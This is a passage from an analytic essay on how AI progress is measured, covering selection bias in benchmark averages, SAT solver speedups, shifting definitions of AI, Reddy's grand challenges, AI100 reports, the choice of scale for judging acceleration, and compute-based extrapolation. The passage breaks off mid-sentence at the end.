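Leaving out one area adds more than 120 years to the forecast based on the average. The median doesn't change, because three areas are tied at 5% in the middle. It would change if there were no tie, or if enough successful areas were left out.

Both biases can occur at once, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. If people forget the three slowest areas and also stop counting the fastest one, the remaining six average 9.2%, which is close to the true 10.9% only by luck.

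People also sometimes remove solved areas from an average on purpose, as AI Impacts did with answers of 100% or more. Makers of composite scores for AI models routinely remove solved tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and combines the results into an index, dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in September because the best models had saturated it. It added two tests, including GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, on which the best model scored 33.2%.

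VentureBeat reported that after an earlier overhaul of the index, in January 2026, top models scored 50 or below, compared with 73 on the old version. The scores fell because the tests had changed. Replacing saturated tests was sensible, but a chart that joined the two versions into one line would show AI declining during a year of rapid progress.

### Satisfiability problems, chosen in two ways

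*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) lets us compare Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems chosen for a contest with SAT problems chosen to illustrate progress. A SAT problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. A solver has to find values that make the whole formula true or show that there are none.

Grace used the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. Most of the problems changed each time, but 189 industrial or handmade problems appeared in two consecutive contests and had been solved by at least one program. For each problem, she divided the best time in the later contest by the best time in the earlier one, then averaged the ratios, counting every problem equally. The average was 0.65 over two years, so solving time fell by about 19% a year (√0.65 ≈ 0.81).

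The other set came from the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva, who had picked problems to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. The time to solve one of them, bf1355-638, fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, or by about 82% a year. If it had fallen by 19% a year, the problem would still have taken roughly 400 seconds in 2001.

| Problems | Period | Fall in solving time per year |
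|---|---|---|
| 189 competition problems | 2007–2011 | 19% |
| – first two years | 2007–2009 | 13% |
| – last two years | 2009–2011 | 36% |
| Random problems, 25th percentile of times | 2007–2011 | 12% |
| Random problems, 75th percentile of times | 2007–2011 | 29% |
| bf1355-638, picked to illustrate progress | 1994–2001 | 82% |
| c6288, from the same list | 1994–2001 | Never solved |

Marques-Silva's list includes failures such as c6288, which no solver finished within 3,000 seconds in any of the four years he recorded. A solver from 2008 also failed on it in a later comparison. The problem shares its name with a standard test circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and, according to *ISCAS-85 C6288 16x16 Multiplier*, has only 2,406 logic gates. So even within one list, chosen by one expert, measured progress on SAT ranges from none to a 180,000-fold speedup.

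Selection probably accounts for a lot of the difference between 82% and 19%, but its share can't be calculated because the two sets differ in other ways. Grace could not tell what hardware produced Marques-Silva's times, so faster computers may account for some of the gain. The competitions used identical machines in 2007 and 2009 and somewhat different ones in 2011.

The periods also differ. Nearly all of the gain on bf1355-638 came between 1994 and 1996, when the time dropped from 1,805 seconds to 0.11. From 1996 to 2001 it fell by about 38% a year, close to the competition rate for 2009–2011 (though times of 0.01 seconds are too coarse to give a precise rate). *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) describes how solvers that learn from dead ends took over in the late 1990s and greatly improved performance. A list that starts in 1994 includes this jump,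 so the choice of years can exaggerate a field's progress as much as the choice of problems can.

Selection also affects the 19% figure. Grace left out cases where every solver ran out of time, which kept problems like c6288 from lowering the average but also excluded gains from problems that went from impossible to solvable. She also warned that her weighting gives too much influence to problems that somebody happened to solve unusually quickly in the first year, which makes progress look slower than it was.

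Grace's report also contains an unexplained discrepancy. Its summary puts SAT progress at 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem. The 12% for the quicker random problems fits that range, but the 19% and the 29% do not. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the summary's range, so readers who start there will get a lower figure than the detailed results support. The contrast with the hand-picked problem holds whichever figures are used.

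### What happens to the old problems

Researchers can drop problems from a test set because they have become too easy, just as people stop counting solved areas as AI. To compare solvers and computers from about twenty years apart, Fichte and colleagues considered a set of 241 SAT problems from a 1992–93 challenge. A modern solver finished 225 of them, most in under a second, so they rejected the set and used a newer one. The same solver averaged 86 seconds per solved problem on the newer set, compared with about 5 on the old one.

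This was reasonable, but a rate based only on problems that are still interesting leaves out everything that went from hard to trivial. Grace mentions a similar worry about her own data, that the organisers may have reused problems they expected to stay at a certain level of difficulty.

Laurent Simon, who helped found the modern series of competitions, raised the opposite concern, arguing that the way organisers choose recent problems might favour recent solvers. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The SAT Museum* by running winning solvers from 1992 to 2022 on the same hardware, using competition problems from 2002, 2011 and each year from 2019 to 2022. If Simon was right, the newer solvers' advantage should have faded on the 2011 problems. It did not, and newer solvers generally did better on all six sets. The order varied a little, and on the 2002 problems a solver from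 2019 beat the 2022 winner.

Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all take part in the competitions or help run them, and so have an interest in showing that solvers keep improving. Developers also practise on problems from past contests, which gives later programs an advantage on earlier sets. Still, the museum makes it hard to believe that the choice of problems created the whole improvement. It tells us much less about the size of the improvement, because all six sets come from the same series of contests.

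### Grace's rules for choosing evidence

Grace recommends relying more on assessments that people planned before they knew the results. A competition is therefore better evidence than a retrospective, and a problem singled out early is better evidence than one chosen after progress on it had begun. She also advises readers to consider an author's motives. One of her sources on physics simulations was a report that argued for large-scale simulation, so its writers had an obvious reason to feature algorithms that had improved quickly. Similarly, she noticed mixed integer programming, a kind of mathematical optimisation, partly because of its gains.

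Choosing benchmarks in advance doesn't remove all the distortion, because people still have to decide which problems get one, and they may pick those where they expect progress. Grace also points out that what is easy to measure may improve faster than what is not, especially when researchers use the measurement to guide their work. For example, a speech recogniser's errors in a quiet room are easier to track than the range of situations in which it works well. She therefore thought that most of her own figures would overestimate the progress people care about.

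But she did not want to discard the optimistic samples, because they are useful evidence about the high end of progress. In the example with ten areas, one area covered half the distance to human level in twenty years. That area, with 20 years left, matters more than the median one, with 380, to someone who wants to know how soon any area might reach human level.

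## How can a field be held to the definition it had decades ago?

Choosing a test in advance is easy when the contest is next year. To judge progress over twenty or thirty years, somebody has to reconstruct what people once wanted from the field, and AI researchers have changed what counts as part of theirs several times.

### How AI's borders moved

The questioner in 1991 who doubted that Hanson's paper could be AI "since it uses math" took a side in a long dispute. The "neats" wanted AI to rest on mathematics and formal theory, while the "scruffs" were content with untidy programs that worked. By 2012 Hanson thought the neats had won easily. Someone who shared the questioner's view would exclude probabilistic reasoning from the AI of 1991, while most researchers today would include it.

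AI had no agreed boundaries at first. The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history that draws on 45 interviews, describes how the leading participants then went separate ways. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon imitated human thinking, John McCarthy relied on formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. In 1991 Roger Schank, a prominent language researcher, was still trying to separate "real" AI from ordinary software engineering. He thought a real AI program had to rest on a theory that would probably scale up from toy problems.

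Neural networks are programs made of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learn by adjusting the connections between them. They went in and out of favour twice. Frank Rosenblatt developed an early version, the perceptron, in 1958. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single layer of such units cannot solve certain simple problems, and interest collapsed. It revived in the mid-1980s, when researchers showed that networks with several layers can solve them, as Shadbolt recounts in *From So Simple a Beginning* (2022). By the early 2000s neural networks had fallen out of favour again because they were hard to train.

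Then in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest in recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. Koch and Peterson point out that its design was nearly identical to that of a network from 1989, but with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000. They also tracked papers on five families of methods at 14 conferences from 1993 to 2018. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while work on the other families stayed flat even though the field was growing fast. A definition of AI from 1975 might therefore leave out the approach that now dominates it.

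Ideas of what counts as progress changed as well. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was the main funder of American AI until the 1980s. It gave large grants to a few elite laboratories with few conditions. A history commissioned by DARPA, quoted by Koch and Peterson, found that DARPA's managers lacked the expertise to assess the work. They judged it by the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" in the room when researchers gave talks.

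In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest instead. Speech recognition programs would transcribe new recordings, and the most accurate would win the grant. At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University. The following year, with five more teams, the statistical approach won decisively. Such contests spread to other subfields, and eventually a record score did more than a new theory to get a paper into the leading machine-learning conferences.

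The new standard was narrower than the old one. Early papers on machine learning often included a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how much data a program needed. Tables that give only accuracy have largely replaced these graphs. Someone who judged today's systems by the standards of 1988 would also ask how efficiently they learn, and might well be less impressed. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning won because it made the best use of data and computing power, without any major intellectual advance. Their explanation is open to dispute, but the change of standards is well documented.

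### A procedure for fixing the old definition

With borders this mobile, asking people to remember the old definition is not enough. A more reliable procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a base year for a reason that has nothing to do with how the field has done since.
2. Take the definition from documents of that year.
3. List the tasks before looking up any results.
4. State what human level means for each task.
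5. Decide how to treat tasks that have merged, split or vanished.
6. Have several raters score the tasks independently.

Going back a round number of years is a good enough way to choose the start date in step 1. It stops people from picking a date just before a breakthrough, which would make progress look faster, or just after one.

Step 2 needs more than one kind of document, because each has its own gaps:

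| Document | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Founding proposal | The field's ambition | A pass mark for each goal |
| Call for papers | The range of areas, including unfashionable ones | What success in each area would be |
| Textbook contents | What teachers considered central | The newest work |
| Classification scheme | How areas relate to one another | Goals, and areas too new to have a heading |
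| List of grand challenges | Goals, often with a clear finish line | Routine work, and other people's priorities |
| Contest rules | Exact tasks and scoring | Whatever nobody knew how to score |

The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop defined AI extremely broadly. McCarthy and his co-authors conjectured that a machine could be made to simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They named some topics, including the use of language and neural networks, but did not say how anyone would know when a machine had mastered them. Nearly everything AI researchers have done since would count as progress under this definition, so it can't be used to tell a fast field from a slow one. It is still useful for settling arguments about what counts as AI. For instance, it shows that AI included learning from the start.

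Calls for papers and classification schemes divide the field finely, but a heading such as "planning" doesn't specify a task, so whoever compiles the list has to read some of the papers published under it that year. Reading them also helps avoid misunderstanding terms whose meaning has changed, such as the "language models" of 1991.

### Reddy's list, scored in 2021

Raj Reddy's list of grand challenges comes closest to a ready-made set of tasks. He presented it in 1988 as president of AAAI. A panel of 17 experts reviewed six of his challenges in AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). (AI100 is short for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, based at Stanford University.) The panel sorted them into those that were "fully or significantly solved" and those still open:

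| Reddy's challenge | Panel's verdict in 2021 | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A system that reads a textbook and answers questions | Solved | How many wrong answers are acceptable |
| A world-champion chess machine | Solved | Very little |
| An accident-avoiding car | Solved | Whether the car assists a driver or drives itself |
| A translating telephone | Solved | How good the translation has to be |
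| Mathematical discovery | Open | Whether proving other people's conjectures is enough |
| Machine tools that make more tools from local materials | Open | How much of the work belongs to AI |

Only the chess challenge had an unambiguous test of success. The panel admitted in a footnote that the textbook challenge was arguably only partly solved, because the language model GPT-3 answered many questions reasonably well and others not at all. It also counted the accident-avoiding car as a success, although the same report observed that the predicted rapid progress in fully autonomous driving had not happened. These two statements are compatible if Reddy's car only has to help a driver, but the challenge might not count as solved if the car has to drive itself.

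The entry for mathematics is already out of date. The 2021 panel wanted a machine to generate an interesting new conjecture and prove it in a way that people understand. Five years later, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the next panel put mathematics among the fields that AI is already transforming. But a program that proves a famous old conjecture has met only part of the 2021 standard, since somebody else supplied the conjecture. A rater would have to go back to Reddy's words to decide whether that matters.

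Four of the six challenges were judged solved, but the other two might have been nearly finished or barely begun, so we can't conclude that AI was two thirds of the way to solving all six. Measuring the rate of progress with a list like this requires a graded score for each task.

Still, the list has aged much better than a list of promising methods from 1988 would have, because its goals outlasted the methods of the time. Reddy's team used hand-written rules and lost the 1987 speech contest, and other researchers later got speech recognition and translation to work with programs that learn from data.

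### Pass marks, and tasks that change shape

The car example is a good reason to define human level in writing (step 4). The sponsors of an AI challenge based on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, did this well. As the 2021 panel described it, a program must work within the contestants' time limit, earn a gold-medal score, and produce solutions that an automatic checker can verify in ten minutes. AI systems have since reached gold-medal scores, and anyone can look up whether a particular system also met the other requirements.

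Step 5 can change the result as much as the choice of tasks does. Suppose a subfield had three tasks in the base year. After twenty years, the first has gone 60% of the way to human level, the second 20% and the third 2%. The first became so popular that researchers split it into three tasks, which have gone 90%, 60% and 30% of the way. The third dropped out of the subfield because researchers gave up on it.

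| Treatment | Average | Years left at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three original tasks | 27% | 53 |
| Each part of the split task counted separately | 40% | 30 |
| Vanished task left out | 40% | 30 |
| Both changes | 50% | 20 |

Tasks tend to split when many people work on them and to vanish when few do, so counting only today's tasks favours the successes. A fair rule is to give each original task an equal share of the total. If a task has split, raters divide its share among its parts. If it has merged with another, they test the combined system on each of the old tasks. If it has vanished, they keep it on the list and either find the best result anyone achieved or try a current system on it.

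Working out which subfields have split or merged takes some historical work. A project that began in 2026 at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna may make this easier. It will use papers, patents and funding records to trace how subfields have emerged, branched and converged over 75 years, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Mapping the Evolution of AI* (2026).

The raters in step 6 also need an estimate of how well systems performed in the base year. For speech recognition they can start with DARPA's contest scores. In areas without contests they may have to rerun old programs or rely on the results their makers reported, which could come from a few hand-picked toy problems. It helps to have raters who worked in the field at the time as well as outsiders with no stake in it, and to publish the spread of their scores along with the average.

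### Reasoning under uncertainty, defined by method and by goal

In Hanson's subfield, much depends on whether a definition names a method or a goal. The subfield's conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, is named after the problem of drawing sensible conclusions from incomplete evidence, while the title of Pearl's 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, refers to a way of solving it. A specialist in 1991 could have defined the subfield by either the problem or the method.

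The popular method was the Bayesian network. The simplest kind has two variables, such as whether a patient is ill and whether a test is positive. Suppose 1% of patients are ill, and the test is positive for 90% of the ill and 5% of the healthy. Out of 10,000 patients, 90 ill people and 495 healthy people test positive. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 90/585, or about 15%, chance of being ill.

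Real problems have many more variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million combinations (2²⁰), and nobody could estimate a probability for each. A Bayesian network has arrows showing which variables directly influence which others. If no variable is directly influenced by more than three others, the program needs at most eight numbers for each variable, or 160 in total, and it can calculate every other probability from those.

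It is hard to judge how far this method has come since 1991, because it is hard to say what human level would mean. People are bad at this arithmetic, and many would guess that the patient with the positive test is probably ill. Programs were already better than people at the calculation in 1991, much as Faltings and Kautz said of constraint satisfaction, but people were better at deciding which variables and arrows to include.

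The available evidence suggests respectable but unspectacular progress. Hanson and the colleagues he asked in 2012 estimated progress in probability-related areas at 5–10% over twenty years, without acceleration, though he did not say whether he meant the method or the goal. According to Koch and Peterson, Bayesian networks were fashionable in the 1980s and early 1990s, and a related family of methods became popular in the 2000s. After 2013 these approaches lost attention to deep learning. Data scientists still use the older methods widely, but it would be hard to argue that they progressed rapidly.

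The subfield can also be defined by its goal, which is to give good probability judgements from evidence by whatever means. Medical diagnosis was a standard application of the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied hand-written rules and often attached degrees of certainty to their conclusions. Shadbolt reports that by 2022 neural networks were classifying skin lesions and detecting disease in retinal scans as well as the best human experts. On those tasks, the field had more or less reached its goal. However, a system can classify accurately and still be badly overconfident, so accuracy alone does not prove that its probabilities are good.

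Forecasting public events is a more demanding test because it covers almost any subject. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

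That 0.25 is a reasonable starting point for 1991. A Bayesian network could answer only the questions for which somebody had built it, so on a question from tomorrow's newspaper it could do no better than 50%. The fraction of the distance is then

f = (0.25 − B) / (0.25 − C),

where B is the score of a current system and C is the score that counts as human level. Suppose, with invented scores, that a current system gets 0.13, an ordinary informed person 0.15, and the best human forecasters 0.10. Measured against the ordinary person, machines have covered 120% of the distance and are past human level. Measured against the best forecasters, they have covered 80%.

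Either result would be far above 5–10%. Even a mediocre forecaster that can take any question in plain English would be a large advance on 1991, when a specialist had to spend weeks building a network for a single topic. So if the field is defined by its goal, reasoning under uncertainty has advanced a lot, mostly because of a rival method.

Some specialists of 1991 might object that they wanted reasoning they could inspect. Bayesian networks were appealing partly because a person can trace how the program reached its answer, which is much harder to do with large neural networks. If documents from 1991 include explanation among the goals, raters should score it as a separate task, which would lower the overall verdict somewhat.

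Goal definitions are usually better for judging a field's progress, because people generally want the results more than the technique. Method definitions suit other purposes, such as deciding whether a line of research has been worth its funding. Using a method definition for the base year and a goal definition for today, or the reverse, causes problems.

### Objections to using old definitions

One objection is that people in the past were wrong about what mattered, so a field could achieve everything on an old list and gain little from it. Simon, for example, predicted in 1957 that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years, and Reddy still thought chess important enough to include in 1988. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but what IBM had learned was very difficult to apply to anything else.

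The imitation test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 has become dated for a different reason. In its modern version, a machine passes if people mistake it for a human in conversation. The 2021 panel suggested that a better goal might now be a machine that converses fluently without being mistaken for a human, because deception can do harm. By that standard, some of the progress towards passing Turing's test was a step backwards.

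This is a good reason not to treat the old list as a measure of value, but it can still measure speed. Whether researchers reached the goals they had set themselves is a factual question, separate from whether those goals were worthwhile. If raters drop the goals that now look foolish, they will probably drop some because they were easy to reach and others because nobody reached them, which brings back the selection bias.

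A more serious objection is that old definitions leave out abilities that few people foresaw. Neither of AAAI's two lists from 1992 includes image generators, and an assessment of today's AI that ignored them would be absurd. But adding such abilities would bias the estimated rate of progress upwards, because nobody can list the unforeseen abilities that failed to appear.

The best compromise is to keep two lists. The original list gives an estimate of how fast AI has progressed on goals chosen in advance, and a separate list records what else it can do now. The second list is essential for judging AI's current level. Some surprises are old goals in a new form. A chatbot that answers questions about a document is a surprise as a product, but answering questions from a textbook was on Reddy's list.

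Finally, hindsight may affect which old documents people choose and how they read them. Reddy's list is easy to find partly because later writers kept citing it, and they may have cited it because several of its challenges were met. One remedy is to set a rule for selecting documents, such as using every presidential address from a five-year period, including the forgotten ones. Another is to have one group extract the tasks and a different group score them. Some hindsight will remain, since everyone involved knows that chatbots exist, but these methods leave much less room for it than asking veterans to recall what their field was about in 1991.

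### Asking the same questions every five years

It would be easier to write the definition down now and return to it later. AI100 is the most ambitious attempt at something like this. It grew out of a 2008–09 AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI, whose questions were too large for a single study. The panel's organiser, Eric Horvitz, proposed a century-long programme, and Stanford accepted it in 2014. A new group of experts reports every five years.

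The first report, in 2016, concentrated on life in North American cities. For the second, the organisers wrote 12 standing questions that later panels could also answer, prompted by Horvitz's remark that it takes at least two points to define a line. The questions cover public opinion, regulation and dangers as well as technology. Four are especially relevant to progress:

- What are the most important advances in AI?
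- What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?
- What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?
- Does "building in how we think" work as an engineering strategy in the long run?

AI100 says it returns to the same questions and answers them again. The third report came out on 10 November 2026, so there are now two sets of answers. Its 12-person panel included Norvig, one of Hanson's respondents (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and said few people had predicted where AI would be today.

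That judgement deserves some weight, since the panel members know the field well, but the standing questions cannot establish it. Two sets of answers are enough for a rate at best, and a third is not due until 2031. More importantly, the panel answers the same two questions every five years, but the tasks change because it chooses them after the fact. When asked for the most important advances, it will naturally pick whatever went well, and when asked for open challenges, it will leave out those that researchers have solved since the last report.

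The answers from 2021 are more useful than the questions for measuring progress. They include definite goals, such as a robot football team that can beat the human world champions by 2050, and vague but important ones, such as learning from a few examples and recognising cause and effect. Before writing a new list, future panels could score every item on the old one, even those that no longer seem interesting.

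A broader list for the same purpose already exists. In March 2025 AAAI published a report on the future of AI research, led by Francesca Rossi, another of Hanson's respondents, which covers 17 topics, according to AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026). Topics alone have the same weakness as the headings in a call for papers. To make them usable in 2045, somebody would have to add tasks and pass marks now, and record how well current systems do on those tasks.

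Those tasks would need to leave plenty of room for improvement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI is improving faster than the tests built to measure it. A list of only current benchmarks might be useless within a few years, so the list should also include goals that nobody yet knows how to test well, each with a written description of what would count as success.

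## How can one tell whether progress is speeding up or slowing down?

Even when a field's tasks are fixed in advance, whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. Grace pointed out in 2013 that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other measure.

Suppose a translation program gets 80% of sentences right in 2006, 90% in 2016 and 95% in 2026.

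| Measure | 2006 | 2016 | 2026 | First decade | Second decade | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 95% | +10 points | +5 points | Slowing |
| Error rate, as a ratio | 20% | 10% | 5% | Halved | Halved | Steady |
| Sentences per error | 5 | 10 | 20 | +5 | +10 | Accelerating |

All three rows describe the same program. Stretching or compressing the upper part of any scale can make the latest gains look largest or smallest without changing the order of the scores. But if the program had stayed at 90% after 2016, all three rows would show no progress in the second decade, because equal scores remain equal on every scale. The claim that the field has stopped is therefore more robust than the claim that it has slowed, as long as the test is not saturated.

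Grace gives the example of a chess program that keeps doubling in speed. The number of positions it examines doubles each time, so it grows exponentially. But looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions several times over, so each doubling lets the program look only the same fraction of a move further. Its Elo rating, which depends on its wins and losses, also rises by a roughly constant amount with each doubling.

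### Choosing a scale to suit the question

A publisher who pays someone to correct every faulty sentence saves 10 corrections per hundred sentences in the first decade and 5 in the second. The right scale for this publisher is percentage points of accuracy, and on that scale progress has slowed.

Suppose someone wants to send 20-sentence letters without reading them. If errors fall at random, the share of letters with no mistakes rises from about 1% to 12% in the first decade and to 36% in the second. The second gain is more than twice the first, so for this purpose progress sped up.

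Lewis (2026) gives two extreme cases in *General capability*. An autopilot may be useless until it has eliminated almost the last fraction of a percent of its errors. Any success rate above zero at making scientific breakthroughs might be transformative, and raising it further would matter much less. Grace adds that anyone predicting whether AI will speed up its own improvement should probably measure the results in the same units as the inputs.

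Many benchmark scores have no such link to a purpose. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A 20-point gain means 60 more problems solved. That could reflect a real acceleration in mathematical skill, or the system could have gained a single skill that 60 similar problems required. The post recommends using such scores to rank systems or track milestones, and measuring speed only in more natural units, such as the profits an AI agent earns or the time it saves people.

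The post also expresses some confidence in time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which the system succeeds half the time. Lewis is more sceptical. Time horizons have risen exponentially, while the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen in a fairly straight line. He considers the two essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

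The index also assumes a particular S-shaped curve for converting scores to ability. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% on a typical benchmark counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. By this measure, the translation program gains 0.81 units in the first decade and 0.75 in the second, a slight slowdown. Other curves fit the benchmark data about as well and would give different gains.

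Lewis concludes that AI ability has no good scale. His case is convincing for ability in general, but narrower questions often come with a unit, as the publisher's does. It is best to choose the unit before looking at the data. This avoids another form of selection after the fact, in which a writer tries several scales and keeps the one that shows the desired speedup or slowdown.

### The acceleration of 2026

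A language model first learns to predict text, a stage known as pretraining, and its loss measures how badly it does so. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage. (Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.)

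In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), their organisation, METR, which evaluates AI systems, did not find an equal acceleration in the Epoch index.

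The same report has figures for several earlier OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's own version of the index:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, progress almost stopped by the first measure and was substantial by the second. The two measures also rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders. Stretching a scale cannot change how it ranks models, so the two measure different things. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time to later stages of training.

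Even on one scale, a steeper line may not mean a lasting change of pace. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the results of two years of research then appeared all at once. This would produce the same bend even if research had not sped up. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the bend may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that the sample of text was small. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides better evidence of a speed-up, having found strong signs of acceleration on three of four capability metrics.

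### Years or inputs?

Whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down also depends on what it is measured against. People usually measure it per year, but one year may not be comparable to another in which researchers have ten times as much computing power.

In 2021 Mark Xu argued against extrapolating Hanson's survey, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI. The typical answer Hanson received, 5% in twenty years, implies 372 more years from 2020. But the computing available to AI researchers had grown roughly a thousandfold over those twenty years, so extrapolating that rate of progress assumes that computing will keep growing as fast.

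Xu calculated the growth over 372 years from two trends:

- If the world economy grows by 3.5% a year, and spending on the largest training run grows with it, spending rises by a factor of 1.035³⁷², or more than 10⁵.
- If the price of an operation falls tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar buys 10^(372/7.7), or about 10⁴⁸, times as many operations.

Multiplying the two gives about 10⁵³. Without rounding it is closer to 10⁵⁴, but this doesn't affect the argument. GPT-3, one of the largest models of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, so by 2392 the largest training run would take about 10⁷⁶.

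Xu considers this absurd, because it is vastly more computing than he thinks evolution needed to produce human intelligence. He acknowledges that the price trend would run into physical limits long before then. He also left out the recent surge in spending on AI; including it would have made the result more extreme.

He concludes that the experts' percentages must speed up as inputs grow, and illustrates this with savings. One dollar that grows by 10% a year becomes $1 billion after 217 years and $10 billion after 241. If the target is $10 billion, the saver has a tenth of it at $1 billion. Extrapolating in a straight line from there gives a total of 2,174 years, which is nine times too long. On a logarithmic scale, which counts multiplications by ten, the saver was a tenth of the way at $10, after about 24 years. Ten times that is 240 years, which is about right.

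Xu also considers chimpanzees, which appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans and have brains more than a tenth the size of ours. Yet he thinks people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90% of the way to human level. If he is right, the last stretch of growth in inputs brings a disproportionate share of what people count as progress. This argument is suggestive at best, because nobody had asked experts to rate such an AI, and human and chimpanzee brains may differ in more than size.

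One reply is that computing may not be the bottleneck. If researchers would not know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computing, they may need centuries of new ideas, and the growth in computing over the past twenty years may have contributed little to the 5%. In that case, projecting the growth in computing forward leads to no absurd conclusion. Evolution is some evidence against this reply, since it produced intelligence without any understanding, but we cannot infer from it how much computing a human research programme needs.

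Hanson might also accept that his forecast is about growth in inputs. In one blog post he converted three centuries into about twenty doublings of the world economy, then imagined an economy run by emulated human brains that doubles every month and so completes the last ten in ten months. This answers the objection that calendar time is the wrong measure. It does not make 10⁷⁶ operations any more plausible, so he would still have to say that the input that matters is something other than computing power. Xu sent him a draft and received no response.

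The size of the problem also depends on whose answers one extrapolates. Applying Xu's two trends to the larger 2016 survey gives much lower requirements:

| Survey answers | Years from 2020 | Growth in computing | Operations in the largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents | 372 | 10⁵³ | 10⁷⁶ |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area | 142 | 10²⁰ | 10⁴³ |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 36 | 10⁵ | 10²⁸ |

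Xu regards 10⁴³ as still extremely high but more arguable, and the last row is not absurd. His argument is therefore strong against extending Hanson's answers in a straight line over four centuries, but it does not show that the respondents were wrong about the twenty years they had seen.

### Separating better methods from more computing

Whether computing power is the bottleneck depends partly on how much of past progress came from it. In 2013 Grace estimated the contribution of better methods by subtracting the approximate contribution of faster hardware from the overall improvement. In the six areas she studied, better methods contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the total.

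For language models, researchers usually measure how much less computing a new method needs to reach the same level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this with a curve of ability against the computing used in training. A better method shifts the curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain.

Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The company calculates from the older models that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model. Better methods therefore reduced the computing needed by a factor of 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3. The company also used three times as much computing, so the total improvement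 was tenfold, with methods and computing contributing about equally.

The gains from better methods and from more computing can't be separated completely, because some methods help more when computing is plentiful. Davidson's company could instead test its 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations. The old methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, so the gain would be 2.5-fold rather than 3.3-fold. The rest of the 3.3-fold gain came from using the new methods on a larger scale.

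Over longer periods the difference can be much larger. The Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, replaced an older one called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times at 10¹⁷. Extrapolating to the amount of computing in use when the Transformer came out in 2017 gives an advantage of about 91 times. Researchers who credit the invention with that entire advantage are including some gains that came from growth in computing.

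Estimates of the yearly gain consequently vary a lot:

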